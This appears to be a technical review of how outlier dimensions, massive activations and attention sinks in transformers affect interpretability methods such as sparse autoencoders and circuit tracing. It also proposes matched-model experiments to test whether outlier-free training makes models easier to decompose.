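In *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023) argue that outlier dimensions can be among the most informative coordinates. They fine-tuned eight small language models on five yes-or-no tasks, then tried to predict the answers by applying a threshold to the single coordinate with the highest variance. This averaged 79.7% accuracy in GPT-2, compared with 81.9% for the full model. The corresponding figures were 69.4% and 83.6% in BERT, and 71.2% and 88.2% in RoBERTa.

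This is consistent with the poor performance of PC1 alone, because fine-tuning can move the answer to a task into a coordinate that previously held something else. Removing a large coordinate from a fine-tuned model could therefore remove the answer.

Outlier dimensions can also be useful without fine-tuning. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, studied the last layer of eight language models, where 4 to 38 dimensions have extreme values on at least half of all inputs. Setting these dimensions to zero cut next-token accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3% in Pythia-12B and from 49.9% to 32.2% in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. OPT-13B and Gemma-9B rely little on theirs and lost less than half a point. Removing the same number of random dimensions changed accuracy by at most 0.1%. In most of the models, the outlier dimensions raise the scores of common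 words such as "the".

Setting a coordinate to zero removes its constant part as well as its variation, so these losses overstate how much the coordinates reveal about a particular text. Replacing the values with their averages might do much less damage, as it does with LLaMA 2 7B's massive activations. But Macocco and colleagues also found that many of the outlier dimensions in Pythia-12B vary with how common the predicted word is.

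A model trained without outlier dimensions might favour common words through a direction spread over many coordinates instead of through a single large coordinate. If so, a linear probe could read that direction just as easily.

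## Is circuit tracing more accurate in models without outliers?

Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 makes one circuit method, direct logit attribution, exact. Nobody seems to have shown that removing outliers alone makes any circuit method more accurate, and nearly all outlier-free models keep their normalization layers. These layers matter because circuit tracing, unlike probing a single activation, has to account for how a signal passes from block to block, and each block begins by normalizing its input.

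### How circuit methods make a transformer linear

Circuit analysts want to split an output into contributions that sum to that output. Attention and normalization prevent this because they multiply or divide each part of the signal by numbers that depend on the other parts. A common solution is to record those numbers on one prompt and treat them as constants.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, apply this idea to whole prompts:

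1. They train a cross-layer transcoder, a sparse network whose features read the residual stream at one layer and help rebuild the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones.
2. They run the original model on a prompt and record its attention weights and normalization denominators.
3. They replace the MLPs with the transcoder's features, hold the recorded numbers fixed, and add back whatever the features failed to rebuild as constant "error nodes".
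4. They compute how much each active feature adds to each later feature and to the output scores.

For a feature *s* that writes to a single layer, the contribution to a later feature *t* is

A(*s* → *t*) = *a*ₛ · **d**ₛᵀ J **e**ₜ

Here *a*ₛ is the activation of *s*, **d**ₛ is the direction it writes, and **e**ₜ is the direction that *t* reads. J is a fixed linear map that sums all routes from *s* to *t* through attention heads and the residual stream. The resulting attribution graph reproduces the model's output exactly on that prompt. But it takes the attention weights as given, so it doesn't explain why a head attended to one token and not another.

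Direct logit attribution uses the same method, but only for the last step. It divides a component's output by the recorded scale of the final normalization layer, then multiplies the result by the output weights.

Attribution patching uses gradients instead. It approximates activation patching, in which an analyst copies an activation from a "clean" prompt into a "corrupted" one and measures the change in the output *f*:

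Δ ≈ ∇*f* · (*a*_clean − *a*_corrupted)

The gradient estimates how much each activation affects the output, without a separate run for each one. The estimate is accurate only if the output changes roughly in proportion to the activation.

### How one massive activation sets the scale

RMSNorm divides a vector *x* by σ(*x*) = √(Σ*x*ᵢ²/*d*), so every coordinate affects the scale of all the others. Let *c* be what one component wrote to the stream, and *w* the output weights for one token. The component's true direct effect compares the score with and without *c*, while direct logit attribution (DLA) keeps the original scale:

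direct effect = *w*ᵀ*x*/σ(*x*) − *w*ᵀ(*x* − *c*)/σ(*x* − *c*)

DLA = *w*ᵀ*c*/σ(*x*)

Direct logit attribution matches the direct effect of removing *c* if the removal leaves σ unchanged. They can differ if σ changes. Suppose σ is 1, and *c* supplies 36% of the residual stream's squared length and is perpendicular to the rest of the stream. *c* adds 2 to the score and the rest adds 4. Removing *c* lowers σ to 0.8, so the rest now adds 4/0.8 = 5. The score drops from 6 to 5, so the direct effect is 1, but direct logit attribution gives 2.

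Adding a massive activation of 2,400 to one coordinate of a 768-dimensional stream raises the scale from 1 to 86.6, and *c* then adds only 0.023. Removing *c* now changes σ by about 0.002%, so direct logit attribution is almost exact for *c*. But it fails for the component that wrote the 2,400. If the output weights ignore that coordinate, direct logit attribution gives the component no effect, yet removing it would make every other contribution 87 times larger.

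Gradients are also inaccurate here. Setting the outlier of 2,400 to zero would raise an ordinary normalized value from 0.012 to about 1, but the gradient-based estimate is only 0.023.

The example's proportions are extreme but plausible. According to *the curious case of the bos token*, a LessWrong post on GPT-2 small and other models, activations at later positions are typically about 100 times smaller than at the first token.

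Outliers can make linear methods more accurate for ordinary components. Suppose a constant offset supplies three quarters of the squared length at every token and doesn't affect the score. In the first example, σ would then be 2, direct logit attribution would give 1, and the true direct effect would be 0.90. The error falls from 100% to 11% because the offset makes the scale vary less. A model trained without the offset wouldn't have this advantage, so there is no general reason to expect frozen scales to work better in outlier-free models.

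### First tokens and error nodes in attribution graphs

An attribution graph uses the correct scales for its own prompt, so freezing them causes errors only when someone changes an activation. Ameisen and colleagues perturbed single token positions in the original model and in its linearized replacement, with attention patterns frozen in both. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The differences compounded over further layers, and the replacement was much less accurate about the sizes of the changes than about their directions. The team suspects that the missing normalization denominators are responsible. That explanation fits the arithmetic above, but ordinary components also change the scale, so the result isn't evidence that massive activations cause the problem.

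Reconstruction errors also limit circuit tracing. The largest transcoder for the team's 18-layer research model had 10 million features and a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features and an error of 21.7%. These errors appear in the graph as error nodes, which influence later nodes but have no inputs, so a trace that reaches one stops there. When a request for malware was written in scrambled letters, almost all nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the team could not trace why the model refused.

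Massive activations might make these errors worse. When an MLP writes one, the transcoder has to reproduce a huge output at a single token, and the squared-error loss gives that token great weight. The transcoder could then score well overall while reconstructing poorly elsewhere, as SAEs can. This prediction is based on the form of the loss and would need testing on real transcoders.

A later method also explains the attention weights. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, write the residual stream at each position as a sum of SAE features, a bias and an error. An attention score is the product of a query and a key, so it becomes a sum over pairs:

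score = (Σᵢ *a*ᵢ**f**ᵢ + *b* + *e*)ᵀ W_QK (Σⱼ *a*ⱼ**f**ⱼ + *b* + *e*)

The first bracket describes the token that attends, and the second describes the token it attends to. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a second mention of "Aunt" with "Sally" partly because features that look for a name match features that mark Sally as an aunt's name.

A position's score alone doesn't explain its attention weight, because softmax makes positions compete. If "Sally" has a score of 5 and a sink has a score of 7, "Sally" gets 12% of their combined weight. If the sink's score falls to 3, "Sally" gets 88% with its own score unchanged. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't automatically find such competition. In a model with sinks, a full explanation of a head has to include the sink's score.

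That score should be simple, since the key of a sink with a massive activation is almost constant, but the choice of SAE can make it look complicated. Kamath and colleagues used SAEs on the residual stream because the two other designs they considered, transcoder-like replacements for attention layers and SAEs on attention outputs, accumulated reconstruction error across layers until error nodes dominated the attributions. At tokens with massive activations, TopK SAEs can use nearly all their active features on the dominant direction. The sink's score would then split into dozens of terms with no separate meaning. A model without massive activations would avoid this, but so would PC1 bypass or treating the sink's key as one constant.

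Analysts already make some exceptions for first tokens. In a *circuit-tracer* demonstration on Gemma-2 2B, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) suppressed features for Spanish at every position except the start token. The model then continued a Spanish sentence in English. Leaving out the start token takes one line of code and avoids disturbing the position that many heads use as an attention sink.

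### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

The experiment that comes closest to testing circuit tracing in outlier-free models removes normalization from trained GPT-2 models. Analysts can fold all of LayerNorm into neighbouring weights except the division by the input vector's standard deviation.

*You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (Heimersheim, 2024) replaced LayerNorm's standard deviation with a fixed average. This goes further than an attribution graph, which keeps the scale recorded for each token. Replacing it in every layer at once broke GPT-2 Small beyond repair, but replacing it one layer at a time, with fine-tuning in between, worked. The first token and the end-of-text token initially needed a larger constant because their vectors vary far more across coordinates than other tokens' do. Heimersheim removed these exceptions towards the end. After training on roughly 500 million tokens,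 the best model reached a loss of 3.000, compared with 2.966 for a model fine-tuned the same way with LayerNorm.

Heimersheim took this as evidence that freezing the scale probably hides no important behaviour. The evidence is limited because the original model fails when its scales are fixed, and the fine-tuned model may have learned to work without something the original uses.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, extended the method to all four GPT-2 sizes, up to 1.5 billion parameters. They added a training penalty that pushes the standard deviations of different tokens' vectors towards a common value. On text like its training data, the largest model's loss was 2.505 without LayerNorm, compared with 2.480 for a control fine-tuned for the same number of steps with LayerNorm. On The Pile, another text collection, the average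 loss of the largest model without LayerNorm was 130. Its median loss was close to the original model's, so the high average comes from a few texts on which the model was extremely overconfident.

They then compared the models on several measurements:

| Measurement | Original | Fine-tuned control | LayerNorm removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of direct logit attribution, GPT-2 Small | 49% | 58% | 0% |
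| Peak length of the first token's vector, GPT-2 Medium | about 3,600 | about 3,600 | 300–500 |
| Heads that give the first token at least 30% of attention | 55.3% | – | 45.3% |
| Entropy of the predictions, GPT-2 Medium | 2.86 | – | 2.53 |

The error in the first row is the average gap between direct logit attribution and an attention head's true direct effect, as a percentage of the average direct effect. It was measured on 1,000 texts of 512 tokens each.

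### Separating LayerNorm from large norms

The error falls to 0% because the formulas for the direct effect and direct logit attribution are identical when σ is a constant, however long the first token's vector is. The control rules out fine-tuning as the cause, because the control's error was no lower than the original model's. But the control keeps both LayerNorm and the large first-token norms, and no version removes the large norms while keeping LayerNorm. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the 49% error, if any, is due to large norms.

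Outliers probably account for a small share of the error. The first token is one position in 512, and the normalization scale at every other position depends on that position's own vector. Most of the error probably arises at ordinary tokens, where removing one head's output changes the vector's length. Outlier-free training that keeps normalization would not remove this source of error.

Removing LayerNorm causes the smaller first-token norms. With a fixed scale, a vector eight times longer than usual reaches the next block at eight times the usual size, which creates pressure during fine-tuning to even out the lengths. The added penalty also encourages this, but Baroni and colleagues saw the same change in runs without it.

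The attention sinks mostly survived. The length of the first token's vector fell to at most a seventh of its former peak, but the share of heads with a sink fell by only ten percentage points. Some of this drop could be due to fine-tuning, since there is no figure for the control. The result agrees with Outlier-Safe Pre-Training, where heads also keep their sinks without massive activations. Anyone tracing attention in such a model still has to deal with the sinks.

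Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 Small made no clear difference to the accuracy of attribution patching. Baroni and colleagues tested this on 480 prompts for indirect-object identification. The control's total error minus the LayerNorm-free model's averaged −0.026 across layers, with a standard deviation of 0.082. They had expected normalization to be a major source of error, because its gradient vanishes when a change points along the vector being normalized. They concluded that the model's other nonlinearities, which include softmax attention and the MLPs, probably cause the error.

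Large first-token norms would not have affected this test much. If both prompts in a pair begin with the same token, their vectors at that position are identical, since the first token can attend only to itself. The difference *a*_clean − *a*_corrupted and the estimated effect are therefore both zero there. This is the most direct test available, and it showed no benefit, though one task on one small model can't rule out a benefit elsewhere.

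### Confidence neurons

Part of the error in direct logit attribution comes from a mechanism the model has learned. GPT-2 has "confidence neurons" in its last MLP, which have large output weights but change all the output scores by about the same amount. Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so direct logit attribution assigns these neurons almost no effect. They act through the final LayerNorm. When such a neuron lengthens the residual stream vector, LayerNorm scales down the rest of the vector, which shrinks the differences between scores. If two candidate tokens have scores of 4 and 0, the first has a probability of 98%. Doubling the number LayerNorm divides by reduces the scores to 2 and 0 and the probability to 88%.

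Baroni and colleagues identified the same three confidence neurons in all versions of GPT-2 Medium and replaced each one's activation with its average. Prediction loss rose in the original model, rose less in the fine-tuned control, and did not change in the model without LayerNorm. The smaller rise in the control shows that fine-tuning alone had already reduced the neurons' role. But it is expected that they had no effect without LayerNorm, because they work by changing the normalization scale, which is fixed in that model.

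The LayerNorm-free models are also overconfident, as the drop in entropy in the table shows. Baroni and colleagues suspect that the loss of confidence neurons is only part of the reason. Direct logit attribution became exact partly because the model lost a computation that the method cannot describe. A model trained without outliers but with normalization could keep its confidence neurons, and direct logit attribution would still miss them. Qiu and colleagues describe a similar use of normalization in outlier-driven rescaling, with a large coordinate in place of a neuron.

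### Sparse attention after training

Other evidence comes from models with sparse attention, which have smaller circuits and almost no sinks in their later layers. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, fine-tuned GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo with a binary gate on every attention weight:

output = [A ⊙ softmax(QKᵀ/√*d*_head)]V, with A*ᵢⱼ* = 1 with probability sigmoid(*q*ᵢᵀ*k*ⱼ) and 0 otherwise

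Training minimizes the expected number of open gates while holding the prediction loss close to a target. The target losses were 3.50 for GPT-2 and 2.29 for OLMo, slightly above the original 3.48 and 2.25. After training, 0.22% of attention connections were active in GPT-2 and 0.44% in OLMo.

To find circuits, Draye and colleagues ranked components by activation patching and counted how many they had to keep to explain 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. On a task of copying a sequence of letters, sparse GPT-2 needed 9 attention heads and the original needed 61. Across the other tasks and both models, the sparse circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections.

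Attribution graphs became simpler too. On average, 90% of the attribution score for an edge between two transcoder features came from 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer token pairs. Computing these scores took minutes per graph instead of hours, because closed gates have exactly zero effect. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried 80% of the influence from "large" to the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original.

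The attention sinks mostly disappeared as well. In the original GPT-2, attention to the first token rises after the early layers and stays high. In the sparse model, it drops sharply after the first three layers and is close to zero from the sixth layer on.

The simpler circuits are more likely a result of the sparsity penalty than of the loss of sinks, which the penalty probably also caused. The penalty raises the training loss for every open connection, including connections to a sink, which carry little information and can be closed with little effect on the model's predictions. The gate acts after softmax, so a head doesn't need a sink to produce no output. The penalty also removes connections that do carry information, which leads the model to do each task with fewer heads. Gated attention and softmax-1 remove sinks without penalizing open connections.

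The sinks are also an unlikely cause because of how Draye and colleagues measured circuits. If the clean and corrupted prompts share their first token, its value vector is the same in both, so swapping it changes nothing. Sink connections should therefore rank low in the original model's circuit, and deleting them could not reduce 61 heads to 9. Testing a version with the gate but no penalty, or one with a penalty that excludes the first token, would help separate the two explanations.

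These results also measure the size of circuits more than their accuracy. Transcoders for both versions of GPT-2 had replacement scores above 80%, meaning that features, rather than error nodes, carried most of the influence on the output. The sparse model is easier to trace, but only 40–50% of its most important heads match the original's on the two tasks that Draye and colleagues compared, so a circuit found in one model may not explain the other.

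### What Softpick's attention maps leave out

Softpick removes attention sinks without a sparsity penalty, and most of its attention weights are exactly zero. An analyst can drop those connections from an attribution graph without approximation. Softpick's attention maps also no longer have a bright first column that hides the other weights.

A circuit may be complex even if its attention maps are clean. A head multiplies each value vector by its attention weight, so a small weight on a long vector can have more influence than a large weight on a short one. The maps also don't show how many heads a task needs. Sparse maps can still contain attention sinks, as with rectified softmax, which produces many zeros but keeps most of its sinks.

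Zeros in a Softpick map can also hide influence, because tokens with zero weight still count in the denominator. Suppose one token contributes 2 to the numerator and ten others have strongly negative scores. Each of the ten adds about 1 to the denominator, so the first token's weight is 2/12, or 17%, instead of 100%. Freezing attention removes the ten tokens from the analysis, but the analyst needs them to explain why the weight is 17%.

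### What replaces the sink and how hard it is to trace

A model without sinks needs another way to keep heads silent. The alternatives are easier to compare if we write an ordinary sink as a gate. Let *s*₀ be the sink's score, let *s*ᵢ be the scores of the other tokens, and let Z = Σ exp(*s*ᵢ). If the sink's value vector is zero, the head's output is

sigmoid(log Z − *s*₀) · Σᵢ (exp(*s*ᵢ)/Z) **v**ᵢ

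The sum is ordinary attention over the other tokens, and the factor in front scales it down when the sink wins. Each replacement changes this factor:

| Design | What scales the head's output | What the analyst has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Sink with a near-zero value | sigmoid(log Z − *s*₀) | The sink's score, which depends on the current token |
| Learned constant *b* in the denominator | sigmoid(log Z − *b*) | One number per head |
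| Output gate | sigmoid(*w*ᵀ*x*) | One readout of the current token for every gate |
| Register token | sigmoid(log Z − *s*₀), plus whatever the register's value vector adds | The register's score and its contents |

A learned constant *b*, as in GPT-OSS, is the simplest case. It has no value vector and doesn't depend on the text, so the analyst only needs to know its size. The strength of the head's response can still vary, but only through the scores of real tokens, which the analyst has to explain anyway. Softmax-1 is the same design with *b* fixed at zero.

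An output gate adds an input-dependent multiplication, so the contributions are no longer additive unless the analyst freezes the gate along with the attention weights. As with frozen attention weights, a frozen gate doesn't respond to interventions that would change it in the real model. The gate should be easier to explain than attention because its input is a linear function of one token's normalized vector. An analyst could list the features that open or close it without considering pairs of features at two positions.

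The number of gates matters more. In a layer with 16 heads of 128 channels, gating each head takes 16 gates per token, while gating each channel takes 2,048. In Qiu and colleagues' comparison, one gate per head kept most of the improvement in perplexity, so the small loss in performance may be worth accepting for a model that people intend to trace.

Registers are harder to trace in vision transformers than in left-to-right language models. In a left-to-right model, a register at the start can attend only to itself, so its vector is the same for every text. It contributes a fixed vector times the attention weight to each head's output, and the analyst has to decode that vector only once. In a vision transformer, a circuit that passes through a register can combine evidence from many patches, so the analyst has to work out what the register holds for each image.

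Replacing outlier dimensions can complicate circuit tracing more than replacing sinks does. GatedNorm, for example, adds a small nonlinear two-layer network after a normalization layer. The analyst has to freeze or explain that network and still freeze the normalization scale.

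## Which experiments would settle the question?

The most direct test would be to train language models that differ in their outliers but little else, then compare how well SAEs, neurons and circuits explain them. The design below is a proposal, except for the steps credited to a source.

### Training matched models

Crossing two optimizers with two kinds of attention gives four training recipes. The table shows the outliers to expect from each:

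| Optimizer | Softmax attention | Gated attention |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | Sinks, massive activations and outlier dimensions | Outlier dimensions, but few sinks or massive activations |
| Muon | Sinks, and probably the other two | Few sinks or massive activations, possibly outlier dimensions |

These are only expectations, so the team has to measure all three kinds of outlier in every model. *S2D* (2026) reports large outliers with both AdamW and Muon. If the model with Muon and gated attention still has outlier dimensions, a fifth recipe should add the single-scale normalization and embedding projections from Outlier-Safe Pre-Training. Before training any SAEs, the team should use these measurements to choose which model counts as outlier-free.

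Researchers could separate the effects of the optimizer and the gate by training four models, one for each combination of optimizer (AdamW or Muon) and attention (softmax or gated). If they compared only AdamW with softmax against Muon with gating, they couldn't tell which change caused a difference. Everything else should stay the same, including the tokenizer, the start token and the order of the training data.

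The recipes will learn at different speeds, so the team should save checkpoints often and compare models at the same validation loss and after the same number of tokens. Both comparisons are needed because models trained on equal tokens may differ in ability, while matching the loss means stopping some models earlier. Stopping early could itself reduce outliers, since *S2D* finds that they are more severe in image-text models with more extensive pretraining.

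Training the models would take a moderate amount of compute. Zuhri and colleagues needed about 18 hours on eight H100 GPUs to train a 340-million-parameter model on 52 billion tokens. Training four recipes with three seeds each would take about 1,700 GPU-hours at that size. At 1.8 billion parameters and 104 billion tokens, the same runs would take about 11,000 GPU-hours. The smaller size is enough for a first test, because sinks appeared in their softmax model within 10,000 steps. A second size is still worth testing, since Softpick matched softmax at 340 million parameters but not at 1.8 billion.

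### The arm that is usually missing

The team would then compare three arms:

1. the ordinary model with a plain SAE
2. the ordinary model with an SAE corrected for outliers
3. the outlier-free model with a plain SAE

Let Q₁, Q₂ and Q₃ be their scores on some measure where higher is better. The apparent benefit of outlier-free training splits into two parts:

Q₃ − Q₁ = (Q₂ − Q₁) + (Q₃ − Q₂)

Correcting the analysis is enough to get the first part of the gain, and only the second part requires a different model. For example, centering raised the number of biological concepts that an SAE found in ESM3 from 73 to 127. Suppose an outlier-free version of ESM3 also reached 127 without centering. That would be 54 more concepts than the original model without centering, but no more than the original model with centering.

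The second arm is usually missing because two separate groups do the relevant work. Quantization researchers train outlier-free models and compare them with ordinary ones, but they rarely train SAEs. Interpretability researchers correct their SAEs but rarely train language models. The DINOv2 test by Delisle and Tan includes all three arms, but it covers a vision model and has only one trained model per condition.

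For the correction, the team should subtract the center of the activations and use PC1 bypass. Removing one component is probably enough. In Pythia-160M, Delisle and Tan found that removing PC1 raised top-50 sharing from 4% to 86%, and removing 2 to 50 components gave 74–90%. A simpler correction, initializing one SAE feature along PC1, raised sharing from 5.5% to 68% in GPT-2 but worsened median content FVU from 0.149 to 0.165.

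The corrected SAE should have one fewer active feature to offset the extra number that bypass stores. A control that bypasses a random direction would show whether the choice of direction matters. In DINOv2, bypassing a random direction left content FVU at 0.344, compared with 0.333 for bypassing PC1.

Improvements to dictionary training that are unrelated to outliers should be used in all three arms. For example, *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) constrains the dot product of each feature's encoder and decoder directions to equal 1, which nearly eliminated dead features and made dictionaries more consistent across seeds. Using this constraint only in the second arm would give that arm an unfair advantage.

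Another useful experiment would be to try PC1 bypass on the outlier-free model. A large improvement would mean that the model still has a dominant direction, perhaps spread over many coordinates.

### Rotating a trained model

Training SAEs on an ordinary trained model's residual stream after a random rotation would show whether special coordinates matter to an SAE. Quantization researchers already apply such rotations without changing the model's outputs.

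The SAEs should score the same before and after rotation, unless Adam trains them better in one set of axes. If the scores match, the absence of special coordinates can't explain an advantage in the third arm. If the rotated model scores higher, analysts could rotate activations before training any SAE, and the second arm should include that step. The team should use several random rotations and 32-bit arithmetic, and check that rotation leaves the model's outputs unchanged.

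Testing rotation and bypass separately and together would show which affects the SAE, the special coordinates or the dominant direction. Rotation removes the special coordinates but keeps the dominant direction, while bypass hides the dominant direction without changing the axes.

### Measurements and how they can mislead

| Measurement | How it can mislead | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Content FVU | The models have different variance to explain | Compare with a PCA baseline, and score ordinary tokens separately |
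| Loss when the SAE output replaces the activation | Percentage scores depend on how badly the model fails without the activation | Report the increase in nats |
| Cross-seed sharing | PC1, sparsity and training length all affect matching | Remove PC1 before matching, and use the same SAE settings |
| Blind feature explanation scores | Features of an untrained model can also score well | Include an untrained model, and exclude special tokens |
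| Neuron explanation scores | A neuron can look clear only at its strongest activations | Sample the full range of activations |
| Probe accuracy | Outliers can slow or distort the fitting | Standardize or whiten, and tune the penalty for each model |
| Circuit size at fixed faithfulness | Error nodes, sinks and gates may go uncounted | Count them, and use tasks that all the models can do |

An SAE may have a higher content FVU only because the model's variance is spread over more directions. Dividing by the PCA baseline's content FVU partly accounts for this, since the baseline roughly measures how hard the model's content is to compress. The ratio is 0.39 for GPT-2 and 0.68 for Qwen-2.5-7B.

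Percentages of "loss recovered" can mislead here because the usual baseline sets the whole activation to zero, which also deletes any massive activations. Suppose two models each have a loss of 3.0, and replacing the activation with the SAE's reconstruction raises it to 3.2 in both. If zeroing the activation gives a loss of 12 in the ordinary model and 8 in the outlier-free one, the SAEs recover 97.8% and 96% of the loss, respectively. The ordinary model's SAE looks better even though both SAEs increase the loss by 0.2.

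The share of features that recur across seeds depends on SAE settings. In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that raising the number of active features from 32 to 80 increased the share that almost never recur from 5.3% to 11.8%. Training length matters even more. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares Gemma-2-2B SAEs with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. Under a strict matching rule, an SAE trained on 5 million tokens shared 2% of its features with the reference, and one trained on 50 million shared 29%. Reconstruction came close to the reference with much less data, so an SAE's reconstruction score can settle while its features are still changing. Every arm of the experiment should therefore train its SAEs on the same number of tokens, preferably at least 500 million.

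The SAEs must also be initialized independently. Brzozowski and Chung report that the apparent stability of one SAE design, the archetypal SAE, came from starting every run from the same clusters. Decoder directions are comparable only between SAEs trained on the same language model, because two separately trained models can represent the same feature in different directions. Features from different models must instead be matched by when they activate on the same text.

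Explanation scores are the easiest to misread. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights and found that automated explanations could still score highly, even though few features recurred across seeds. The choice of training tokens also affects the results. Ghosh and colleagues compared random sampling with a method that picks activations far from those already chosen, which favours very long vectors. The second method gave higher explanation scores in 79% of matched comparisons but worse reconstruction. Random sampling is safer here because the second method would select many tokens with massive activations in the ordinary model and few in the outlier-free one.

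For circuits, the team could count the components in the smallest set that preserves 90% of a model's preference for the right answer, then repeat the count at other thresholds. Baroni and colleagues suggest a related test of whether methods that build circuits from sparse features work better in models without LayerNorm.

### Which benchmarks to trust

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested six measures from SAEBench, the standard evaluation suite for SAEs. Two should be left out of these experiments. Spurious Correlation Removal tests whether deleting a few features removes a misleading cue from a classifier, and it ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained ones on synthetic data. Targeted Probe Perturbation tests whether deleting features for one class leaves other classes intact. At its usual setting, its scores had almost no correlation (−0.03) with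 how well an SAE had recovered the true features. At some settings, scores on both measures fell as the SAE trained.

The most reliable of the six was sae-probes, which trains classifiers on a few SAE features for 113 tasks, while the older sparse-probing test uses five datasets. RAVEL's disentanglement score, which checks whether an edit to one attribute leaves others unchanged, also had little noise. But SAEBench's version of RAVEL is built for Gemma-2-2B, so newly trained models would need their own test data.

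Even the good measures can give high scores to bad SAEs. When Chanin shuffled an SAE's decoder directions, which ruins its reconstructions, the sae-probes score stayed at 0.881 and the explanation score at 0.790, because both depend only on when features activate. An SAE with random weights and the same sparsity still scored 0.745 and 0.694. The team should therefore report results relative to a random SAE and pair these measures with one that uses the decoder, such as the loss after replacement.

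### How many seeds

Repeating an evaluation on the same SAE gives slightly different scores. If their standard deviation is *s*, then two SAEs evaluated once each have to differ by about 3.9*s* for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level. By Chanin's estimate, this is 0.008 for sae-probes with five features, 0.016 for automated explanations and 0.035 for the older probing test with one feature. With *S* runs per SAE, the threshold is

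*t* · *s* · √(2/*S*)

where *t* is the 97.5th percentile of Student's *t* distribution with 2*S* − 2 degrees of freedom. This gives about 2.3*s* for three runs and 1.5*s* for five, although Chanin states the lower values 1.6*s* and 1.0*s*.

Differences between training runs are a larger problem. Chanin trained four similar SAE designs from three seeds each and took several checkpoints of every run. Only 7 of 34 scores clearly separated the designs: four measures of reconstruction, two versions of sae-probes and RAVEL's disentanglement score. On several others, a different design scored best for each seed. Such noise could easily hide a small effect of outlier-free training.

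The experiment also needs several language models per recipe, since training more SAEs on one model can't show how much models vary. With *M* models per recipe and *S* SAEs per model, the standard error of the difference between two recipes is

√[2(σ_M²/*M* + σ_S²/(*MS*))]

where σ_M and σ_S are the standard deviations between models and between SAEs. Suppose these are 0.010 and 0.002 for content FVU. A single model per recipe gives a standard error of about 0.014, even with 100 SAEs. Three models with one SAE each bring it down to 0.0083, and three SAEs each only to 0.0082.

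Three language models per recipe is a sensible minimum, and five would be better. The crossed design helps because both main comparisons use all 12 models, six on each side. The threshold for an effect of gating or of the optimizer is then about 1.3 times the standard deviation between models. Three SAEs per model are enough to estimate average sharing.

Identifying which individual features are reproducible takes many more SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues used 96 to find features that recur in at least 95% of runs. With only 20 comparisons, a feature with a true recurrence rate of 90% would have about a 12% chance of recurring every time. Researchers could run this analysis on one layer of two models and use fewer seeds elsewhere.

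Testing seven independent measures at the 5% level gives about a 30% chance of at least one false positive, so the team should name its main measures in advance. Content FVU relative to PCA, the loss after replacement and sae-probes accuracy would be good choices because they are relatively precise.

### What each result would mean

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| The second and third arms match, and both beat the first | Outliers only interfere with the analysis, so correcting for them is enough |
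| The third arm beats the second on most measures | Training without outliers makes the features themselves easier to separate |
| The second arm beats the third | The outlier-free model does the outliers' work in a way that is harder to decompose |
| All three arms match | Outliers matter little for these measures, provided the ordinary model has them |
| The third arm wins on reconstruction but not on explanations or circuits | Its activations are easier to compress but no easier to understand |
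| Both Muon recipes win, with either kind of attention | The optimizer probably matters for reasons other than sinks or massive activations |
| Both gated recipes win, with either optimizer | Removing sinks and massive activations helps, or the gate itself does |
| The advantage disappears at equal loss | The outlier-free model was simply better trained |

A small experiment can miss a real difference, so failing to find one doesn't show that two training recipes produce equally decomposable models. The team should decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, and call two recipes equal only if the confidence interval excludes any larger difference. If the gated models are easier to decompose, training another model with softmax-1 instead of a gate would help separate the effect of the gate from the effect of removing attention sinks.

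### Cheaper tests with public models

Existing models could provide a first answer without any pretraining, though each comparison has a serious confound:

| Comparison | Availability | Main confound |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | Models and SAEs are public | Training data and most attention layers also differ |
| Outlier-Safe Pre-Training and its Adam control | Weights not confirmed | Optimizer, normalization and embeddings change together, and sinks remain |
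| Softpick and softmax | Code is public, weights not confirmed | Attention is very sparse, and many heads are inactive |
| GPT-2 with and without LayerNorm | All sizes are public, with fine-tuned controls | Normalization changes as well as the outliers |
| DINOv2 with and without registers | Small and base models are public | Registers move the outliers and may keep their function |

The Qwen comparison is the quickest because *Qwen-Scope* provides SAEs for every layer of both series. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers and Qwen3.5-9B has 32, so the middle of one should be compared with the middle of the other. The test has to exclude extreme activations, as the Qwen team did, and the result can depend on the cutoff. At layer 30 of Qwen3-8B, Delisle and Tan found that excluding vectors longer than ten times the median cut the first principal component's share of the variance from 75% to 8%, while a cutoff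 of twenty times the median excluded nothing. *Qwen-Scope* has only one SAE for each layer and setting, so it can't be used to measure how many features are shared between SAEs trained with different random seeds.

The 340-million-parameter Softpick model matches its control better than the 1.8-billion-parameter model matches its own, and fewer of its heads are inactive. Zuhri and colleagues found that 9% of heads in the smaller model had almost no output on at least 95% of tokens, compared with 21% in the larger one. A circuit might look smaller just because fewer heads are working. If the weights are unavailable, retraining the smaller model and its control would take about 290 GPU-hours.

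Baroni and colleagues' fine-tuned controls account for the extra training that the LayerNorm-free GPT-2 models received, but not for the added penalty that evens out vector lengths, which they applied only to the LayerNorm-free models. A control with both LayerNorm and the penalty would come closer to isolating the effect of large first-token vectors.

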